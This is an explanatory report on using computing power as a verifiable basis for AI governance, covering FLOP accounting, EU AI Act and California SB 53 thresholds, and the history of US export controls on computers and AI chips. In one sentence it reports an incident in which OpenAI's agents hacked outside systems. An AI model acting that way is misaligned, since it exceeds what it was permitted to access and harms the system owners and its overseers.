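# Verifiable Compute as a Basis for Credible Commitments in AI Governance

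## Compute, commitments and verification

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run artificial intelligence (AI). Today's AI systems learn from very large amounts of data through simple arithmetic operations, which specialised chips repeat an enormous number of times. Developers who pay for more of these operations have generally produced more capable systems, so governments and companies have begun to write amounts of compute into laws and promises. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Some proposals would ban training runs above a certain size, or limit the share of its chips that a company uses for research.

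All of these commitments depend on someone being able to check a count of chips or operations. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a company is being careful with a dangerous technology, but may be able to tell how many chips the company has and how long they ran. The question is whether such a count is a good enough basis for a promise.

### Four ways to count compute

The smallest unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. Total compute is measured in FLOP, and speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). People also count chips, or chip time, usually in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common type of AI chip, running for one hour.

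A chip's advertised speed depends on the number format and on which operations are counted. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, lists its H100 chip at 67 teraFLOP/s (67 trillion operations per second) for 32-bit numbers and at 3,958 for 8-bit numbers. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip can process more of them at once. The higher figure also includes operations that the chip doesn't perform. The hardware can skip zeros when two out of every four values are zero, and NVIDIA doubles the advertised speed to reflect this. The technical reference page *peak FLOPS* omits the doubling and gives about 989 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers.

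A chip's top speed can be used to convert between GPU-hours and operations. A developer running 20,000 H100s at their top speed of 989 teraFLOP/s each would perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach 10²⁶ operations after roughly 58 days, or 28 million GPU-hours. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 40% of their top speed, the same training run takes 146 days and 70 million GPU-hours, two and a half times as much chip time. A limit in GPU-hours is therefore a different commitment from a limit in operations, even if the two look equivalent when signed.

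Developers also mix brands of chip, which makes a plain count misleading. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its 8-bit speed by the H100's (1,979 teraFLOP/s, excluding the doubling from sparsity). Amazon's Trainium2 chip reaches 1,299 teraFLOP/s, so it counts as about two-thirds of an H100. One Amazon campus in Indiana has roughly 700,000 of them, equal to about 470,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion leaves out memory and networking, which also affect how much useful work a chip does.

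### Training and inference

A developer trains a model by feeding it data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model, such as to answer a chatbot user's question. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but a popular product gives an enormous number of answers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D). In 2024, most of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

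A rule about final training runs would leave out most of the computing done by a company like OpenAI. Counting chips would not show whether they are being used for final training runs or other work, since the same chips can usually do both.

### Why a promise needs a check

Two AI companies might each prefer to slow down if the other does too, and each might announce that it will train no model above a certain size. But a company that secretly trains a bigger model gets ahead and faces no penalty for breaking its word. Each company knows this about the other, so neither has much reason to believe the other's announcement or to keep its own.

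Making a promise credible is an old problem in bargaining theory. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money, because a lender could not take it to court if it failed to repay. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on him. They may be unable to make the deal, because nothing would make the prisoner keep his promise once he was free.

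A penalty only works if someone can detect the breach, which is often impossible. A man who sells his vote in a secret ballot cannot prove how he voted, so the buyer may have to pay him if the candidate wins, which both can see, even though he was selling his vote and not the result. Similarly, employers pay salespeople by sales because effort and skill are hard to observe. Where performance is a matter of degree, Schelling adds, the parties may have to draw an arbitrary line, such as a specified loss of stock that counts as evidence of theft.

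Limits on compute are bargains of this sort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous AI directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe). It considers the science of AI safety too undeveloped for that, so it uses thresholds on compute for pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) as a proxy.

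Someone can satisfy a proxy and still defeat its purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about compute. Solid proof that a developer trained a model with fewer than some number of operations shows compliance with the rule, but showing that the rule addresses the danger requires a separate analysis. The paper still treats verification as necessary, since a state that restrains itself while its rivals cheat could end up at a strategic disadvantage.

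### How much to reveal

If each side lets the other inspect it, and inspectors catch any cheating at once, neither side needs to trust the other. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states nevertheless make few agreements to limit weapons because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying.

In their model, one state can secretly build arms and another can respond with a costly measure such as war or an arms race. The two can instead agree that the first state stays unarmed and gets better terms in return. Without inspections, such a deal is possible only if

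δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat, where λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, G is how much better off the cheater is after success than after punishment, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts the future. On the left, S is the most that the other state can offer for compliance. The bracket is the chance that the cheater loses S, either because the new weapons appear or because foreign intelligence detects the work first, which happens with probability τ. If λ is 0.1, the bracket is 0.19 when τ is 0.1 and 0.91 when τ is 0.9, so better detection makes the expected loss almost five times as large.

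Inspections raise the chance of detecting violations. They may also reveal the inspected state's weaknesses to the other state and give the other state its own reason to break the deal. In some cases, no level of inspection is both thorough enough for the inspecting state and safe enough for the inspected one.

In Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to organise its overthrow. As a result, other countries continued to suspect Iraq of having weapons programmes that it no longer had. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed the weaknesses of its forces. The great powers had more success limiting capital ships, the largest warships, because they could verify those limits through ordinary espionage.

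Large data centres are hard to hide and fairly easy to count. Checking what their chips are computing is harder, because the weights, data and code are trade secrets, and some may also be military secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that cryptography can reduce this conflict between verification and secrecy. The party under inspection, called the prover, runs an agreed program on its private data. The verifier sees only the result and evidence that the right program ran on the right data. Chips that sign reports about their own software can supply part of that evidence. Harack thinks existing tools are probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on them to withstand a serious attack by the United States or China.

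### The case for compute

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) made an early call for measuring compute. AI companies had been publishing ethical principles, but outsiders had little way to tell whether the companies followed them. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make verifiable claims instead, meaning statements precise enough for evidence to disprove.

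Brundage and colleagues saw compute as a good subject for verifiable claims, but found no standard way to report it. Developers mix number formats within one training run, combine different kinds of hardware and build on pretrained models, all of which make total compute harder to measure. Brundage and colleagues recommended that at least one AI lab account for the compute of a single project in great detail, to find out whether a standard was feasible. An auditor could then notice that a company had more computing power than it reported using on a project, and ask what the rest was used for. They acknowledged that narrow properties are easier to verify than broad ones like safety, which tend to matter more to society.

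Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make a fuller case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare compute with the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) and argue that it stands out in four ways.

- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and it needs a large building and a grid connection.
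- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds, and there is no comparable measure of a researcher's talent.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

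They rate compute "high" on all four properties and rate no other ingredient "high" on any.

Ownership of the chips is concentrated too. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A verifier would therefore have few owners to approach, but the owner is often not the user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so the company that makes a commitment may not control the data center where a verifier would check it.

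Quantifiability is a weaker argument for governing compute than it first appears. Sastry and colleagues say computing power is easy to measure, report and verify, which fairly describes what a chip can do. It is harder to establish how much of a chip's work went into a particular model, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the field has not fully standardised its measures of training compute. They also concede that finding a data centre does not reveal which models it runs.

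### Reports, thresholds and caps

Rules use amounts of compute in different ways. A reporting duty requires a developer to disclose how much compute it uses but doesn't limit that amount. A threshold is an amount above which a duty begins, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities. A cap is an amount a developer may not exceed. The 2023 executive order required developers to report above a threshold but set no cap.

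Stricter rules require better evidence. A government can still learn roughly who is building what from a report that is off by 30%. If a rule applies above a compute threshold, developers near the threshold have a reason to undercount. If rivals agree to cap compute, one hidden data centre could undo the agreement.

### Four tests for a compute commitment

Most basically, a compute commitment must concern a quantity that someone can measure. To measure "training compute", the parties must agree which stages of training count and how to treat failed runs and borrowed models. If the commitment is about a share of compute, they must also agree on the total.

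Outsiders can check OpenAI's computing capacity only roughly. OpenAI has disclosed it only as electrical power, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Using a second method, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing and the price of a GPU-hour, Epoch AI gets 1.64 million. The agreement makes both estimates more credible. Estimates like these are precise enough to show that OpenAI had far more compute than it did two years earlier, but not whether it had exceeded a limit by 10%.

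A figure can also be accurate but incomplete, so the count has to cover all the relevant compute. Baker and colleagues say a verifier must confirm that a developer's declared computing matches its description and rule out undeclared computing, whether in known data centres, in hidden ones or across large scattered collections of chips. The count can also miss work that falls outside its definition of relevant compute. Sastry and colleagues note that a small model can sometimes match a larger one by producing many candidate answers and choosing among them, so a developer could make up for a limit on training by using more compute for inference.

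Finally, the number has to keep its meaning over time. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford a given number of operations. Algorithms also improve, so a cap of 10²⁶ operations allows a more capable model each year, even if everyone obeys it.

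## Training thresholds in European and Californian law

Two laws in force in late 2026 use training compute to decide which AI models need extra scrutiny. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Developers may train models above these thresholds, but they then take on duties such as publishing safety information or reporting serious incidents. Under both laws, developers calculate their own training compute.

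### The executive order behind the Californian number

The Californian threshold comes from the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies had to report planned training runs as well as current ones, and their reports had to cover the training itself, the protection of the weights against theft, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was only 10²³, since a much smaller specialised model might help someone design a pathogen.

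The order also required owners to report any computing cluster with a theoretical top speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, but it did not specify a number format. At the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 teraFLOP/s, a cluster would need about 101,000 chips to qualify. At NVIDIA's highest advertised speed of 3,958 teraFLOP/s, about 25,000 would be enough.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Californian legislators had already borrowed its main threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Their first attempt at a similar law, SB 1047, would have covered models that exceeded this threshold and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices, according to the California Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but replaces the
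training-cost criterion with one based on the developer's revenue.

### How the AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP

The AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The chapter's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Regulators have no settled test for such capabilities, so the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk.

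According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers set aside chips for a large training run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run begins. The notification gives this estimate to two significant figures and describes the method. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

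A provider can contest the presumption, for example with test results showing that its model is well behind the best models. It cannot argue that its safeguards make a highly capable model safe enough to leave the category, because applying safeguards is one of the category's duties. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose and therefore subject to lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy. The model must also be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video. Even then, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute went into it.

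The Commission's AI Office supervises these rules and gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The EU also amended the Act in 2026, mainly to postpone rules for high-risk AI systems, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

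### How SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that meet both tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

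A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The European maximum of 3% of revenue is far higher, at $15 million even for a company with $500 million in revenue.

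SB 53 does not require developers to disclose how much compute they used. Each company decides for itself whether it is above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and if it decides that it isn't, the state receives no notification that an official could question. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025).

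Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the law's general approach. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence that government bodies can examine. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its capacity for independent assessment. ARI's objection seems right about compute, because a company's count can be wrong for years without anything in the law revealing it.

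The law may also fail to cover an incident involving a model above the threshold. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked outside systems. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, called SB 53's narrower scope a mistake.

New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. All three could lose force if Congress passes a bipartisan draft that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Nobody had formally introduced the draft as of December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

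### Two ways to estimate training compute

The Commission describes two methods for working out a model's total. One starts from the model's design. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are mostly the weights that training adjusts. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations. That makes two operations plus four, so

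C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is a convenient example because the company published the figures. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The other method starts from the hardware:

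C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, H is the peak speed of one chip, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieved. Meta used about 30.8 million H100-hours, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. At a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP/s each, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. At 35% utilisation, the total is again about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

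The model is therefore at almost four times the European threshold and well under the Californian one. The methods agree only if utilisation is 35%, so a real cross-check needs a separate measurement of utilisation. Meta reported 38–43% during pretraining, which gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 10–25% more than the first method. The difference may come from chip-hours lost to interruptions or spent on other work.

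Guessing the utilisation can produce a larger error. The European Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would give 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the first method gives a figure about 31% lower. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%.

The design method assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token, so it can overestimate the compute used to train a "mixture of experts". Many recent models are of this kind and use only some of their parameters at a time. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if P is 37 billion and 6 × 10²⁵ if P is 671 billion. The smaller figure is correct and puts the model below the European threshold.

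The Commission also wants providers to count every operation equally, whatever the number format. A provider that trains with 8-bit numbers therefore has to use the chip's 8-bit speed in the hardware formula. Otherwise it could halve its reported total without doing less work.

A 30% margin is small enough to classify a model like Llama, which is far above the threshold, but it leaves doubt about models near the threshold. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used anything from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the true total could be on either side of the threshold.

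### What counts as training

Both formulas give the compute for one training run, but developers do much more than one run, and the total depends on which of the other work they include. The AI Act counts activities intended to improve a model before its release. The Commission's guidelines turn this into a general rule that providers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

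| Use of compute | Counted towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and the provider's own fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples thrown away | Yes |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model from which the new one learns (distillation) | No |
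| Training separate models that grade the new one's answers | No |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

SB 53 has no comparable list. Its compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers have to decide for themselves whether to count most of the other entries on the European list.

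Reinforcement learning can add substantially to a model's training compute. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful kinds of answers more likely. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on it takes about six. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B generated 5 trillion tokens of attempts and trained on all of them, that would add 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 40% of the original total. Under the European rules, the compute used for training on the attempts plainly counts, and the compute used to generate them presumably does too, since the attempts contribute to the model's capabilities.

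Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission wants it to count the compute for all 100, because finding the best 10 required generating them all. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objects that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and cannot isolate the compute behind the parts they use. Counting the discarded samples removes some of this difficulty because the developer need not trace which samples it kept, but it still has to record which chips generated which dataset.

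The exception for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher", is probably the most important one. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B wrote a trillion tokens of private training text for a student with 8 billion parameters. Writing the text would take about 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and training the student on it would take 4.8 × 10²². The student's total would be about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the European threshold, although its teacher was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵. The exception leaves out the teacher's training for a sensible reason, since counting it again for every student would put even tiny models over the threshold. But a student can then gain much of its ability from compute that is missing from its total.

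Leaving out failed experiments has a similar effect on a company's accounts. The Commission excludes them because, it reasons, they improve a model only through what people learn from them. The amount of compute left out may be large, since Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments.

### Models that someone else modifies

The European Commission treats all later work on a model by its original provider as part of the same model. A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

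The Commission chose a relative threshold because further training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would cover small changes to large models but miss drastic changes to small ones.

The relative rule has some odd results, though. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's total is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider, whereas a new model trained with the same amount would exceed the systemic-risk threshold. The rule also leaves a gap when the original model is below the threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total passes 10²⁵, but the addition is less than a third of the original. The original provider has therefore not crossed the threshold, and the second company isn't a provider. The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission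 could still look at such a case individually. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion.

California counts the operations used in both the original training and later modifications. Under a literal reading, a company that lightly fine-tunes a model already above 10²⁶ operations has a frontier model of its own. The revenue test spares smaller companies from most of the consequences. SB 1047 would have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning.

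### Does more compute mean more risk?

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, made the best-known case against these thresholds in her 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so regulators lack the knowledge that a number like 10²⁵ implies.

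Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that beat larger ones. Llama 3 8B, released in 2024 with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, released a year earlier with 180 billion. The gap in compute is narrower than the gap in size because Meta trained Llama on far more text, about 15 trillion tokens compared with about 3.5 trillion for Falcon. The formula gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so the better model still used about a fifth of the compute. Hooker adds that better data, fine-tuning and extra work at inference can all improve a model without adding much to its training compute.

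Hooker still accepts some uses of compute. She suggests thresholds that adjust as the field changes, for instance by covering the models that used the most compute in a given year. She also suggests combining compute with other indicators of risk.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but defend it as an initial filter. It picks out models that deserve a closer look, while decisions about safeguards should rest on later tests. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when a regulator cannot yet test the model, and an outsider may be able to check the figure. Tests of a model's abilities are a better measure of risk, but they can be run only after the model is built, and requiring them of every developer would be expensive.

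Matteo Pistillo and colleagues similarly argue in their 2025 article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that crossing a threshold should trigger further scrutiny, and that what a developer must do next should depend on other evidence.

This reply answers much of Hooker's critique. If crossing a threshold leads only to a notification and some tests, including a harmless model places little burden on its developer. A dangerous model below the threshold is a harder problem, because it triggers neither. The law firm Pinsent Masons raises this point about DeepSeek, which reached the frontier with less compute than its rivals.

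The reply works better for the AI Act than for California's law. The AI Act lets providers contest the presumption and lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, so officials can correct mistakes in both directions. However, a provider has no duty to notify them merely because its model is close to the threshold, so they have to learn about such a model from someone else. *California SB 53* (2025) has neither correction, so a model below 10²⁶ operations is excluded without further assessment. It acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that addressing them may require another law.

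### How many models are above the lines

A compute threshold is a useful filter only if it selects a manageable number of models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model that Epoch AI placed above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. According to the Carnegie Endowment, outside analysts put only a few models above the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2025.

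These counts are estimates, since many developers publish neither their models' parameter counts nor the chip-hours used in training. They will also keep rising. If OpenAI had used all the chips that Epoch AI estimates it had at the end of 2025 for one training run, at 40% utilisation, it would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP in about four hours and 10²⁶ in less than two days. No company trains a model that way, but the calculation illustrates how small the European threshold of 10²⁵ has become for the largest developers.

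The AI Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says that this level will rise as capabilities improve. The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. In the meantime, a provider slightly over the threshold becomes more likely to succeed in showing that its model is no longer among the most advanced, and the Commission has more such arguments to assess.

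The Commission can adjust the threshold without passing a new law. The French government asked it to do so in January 2025 (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). According to an internal note, a review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*), but by April the Commission had not committed to a change. A higher threshold would reduce paperwork, but the Commission would lose early notice of some capable models, including any that reach the frontier with unusually little compute.

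Changing the Californian number is harder. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power. The state's Department of Technology now recommends changes each year, which take effect only if the Legislature passes them. SB 27, a Californian bill introduced in December 2026, uses 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 10²⁶, combined with a test of more than $1 billion in annual research spending (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026).

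## Export controls on computers and AI chips

The European and Californian thresholds rely on developers to count their own training compute. US export controls instead use a machine's top speed, which is much easier to check. For decades, exporters have needed a government licence to sell fast computers to certain countries, and since October 2022 similar rules have covered AI chips. These controls are the longest-running test so far of a legal limit written in units of computing performance.

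### Computer speeds in the 1990s

In 1991 the US Commerce Department began using MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, to decide which computers needed an export licence. Manufacturers calculated this rating from a computer's design. *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, noted that a higher rating meant more raw speed in principle but did not show how a machine would perform on a given task.

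From January 1996, the limit depended on the buyer's country. Exporters could sell computers to Western Europe and Japan without a licence, and could sell almost none to countries such as Iran and Libya. For China, Russia, India and 47 other countries, exporters needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military and above 7,000 if civilian. The government repeatedly raised the civilian limit, and from August 2000 it applied the same limit to military buyers.

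| Date | Limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| Early 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months, because officials based it on the computers about to go on sale. In August 2000, the fastest mass-market processor reached between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Officials expected computers with eight newer processors to reach 26,000 by early 2001, so they chose a limit of 28,000. IT World Canada reported that officials raised the limit to 190,000 because machines with 32 Intel processors would soon be widely available.

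A limit set this way never stops the sale of an ordinary computer, and it has little to do with how a buyer could use one. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the President's report justifying the August increase covered only 22 military uses of such computers, although a study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) concluded that the government had not adequately justified the next increase either.

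### Linking small computers together

GAO's main finding in 2000 was that controls on individual machines were ineffective, because buyers could link many unrestricted computers into a cluster. Linking the computers added only 10–30% to their cost. Researchers had used ordinary parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. One of GAO's examples was at a research centre in India.

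Clusters reached at most about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel machines. They also lacked the manufacturers' software for scheduling work, so operators had to do much of the scheduling by hand. GAO noted that this manual work might be less of a problem in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap.

MTOPS had also become a poor measure of a single computer's performance. The rating depended mostly on the processor's clock speed and did not account for how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. Experts who met in 1997 found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

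GAO collected a dozen ideas for repairing or replacing the system. One was to tie the limit to a published ranking of the world's 500 most powerful computers so that it would rise automatically, much as Hooker later suggested for AI thresholds. Another was to rate computers with a standard performance test, but some industry representatives warned that once the government chose a test, designers could get around it.

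### Adjusted Peak Performance

The Commerce Department's export control agency replaced MTOPS in 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put into effect an agreement among members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), adds up the weighted speeds of a computer's processors:

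APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's top speed for calculations with 64-bit numbers, in teraFLOP/s. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, which traditional supercomputers used for operating on long lists of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. A computer built from non-vector processors could therefore be three times as fast as a vector machine before it needed a licence.

The new formula took better account of a machine's design, but the limit still went out of date. It began at 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* reproduces the announcement that Wassenaar members had agreed in 2009 to raise it. By October 2023 the limit was 70, more than 90 times the original.

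APP was also a poor measure of AI performance. It counts only calculations with 64-bit numbers, whereas developers train AI models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip can therefore be extremely fast at training AI and still have an unremarkable APP.

### Total Processing Performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced controls on AI chips sold to China. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both a limit on processing speed and a limit of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) on how fast it could exchange data with other chips.

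Companies complained that they could calculate processing speed in several ways. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore defined it more carefully, under the name Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. Each is one multiplication and one addition, so doubling MacTOPS gives the operations per second that manufacturers normally advertise. The bit length is the length of the numbers being multiplied. Because the score includes the bit length, a chip reaches the limit of 4,800 at either 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

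If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts. Exporters leave out the extra speed that NVIDIA advertises for skipping zeros.

NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and the H100 performs 989 trillion:

A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992

H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The A100 is 4% above the limit and the H100 is more than three times the limit.

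### Chips designed to fit the limit

NVIDIA responded to the 2022 rule with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. They had the same TPP as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 GB/s, so neither needed a licence. Chips in a large training run constantly share results, and slower connections can leave them idle. Developers can reduce this idle time by organising the work differently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

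In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that some unrestricted chips were nearly as useful for training AI as the restricted ones. It dropped the limit on connections, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also foresaw that buyers might turn to larger numbers of smaller chips, and added a second measure to prevent this:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area

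The die is the piece of silicon that holds the chip's circuits, and the rule uses its area in square millimetres. A data centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 needs a licence if its performance density is at least 5.92.

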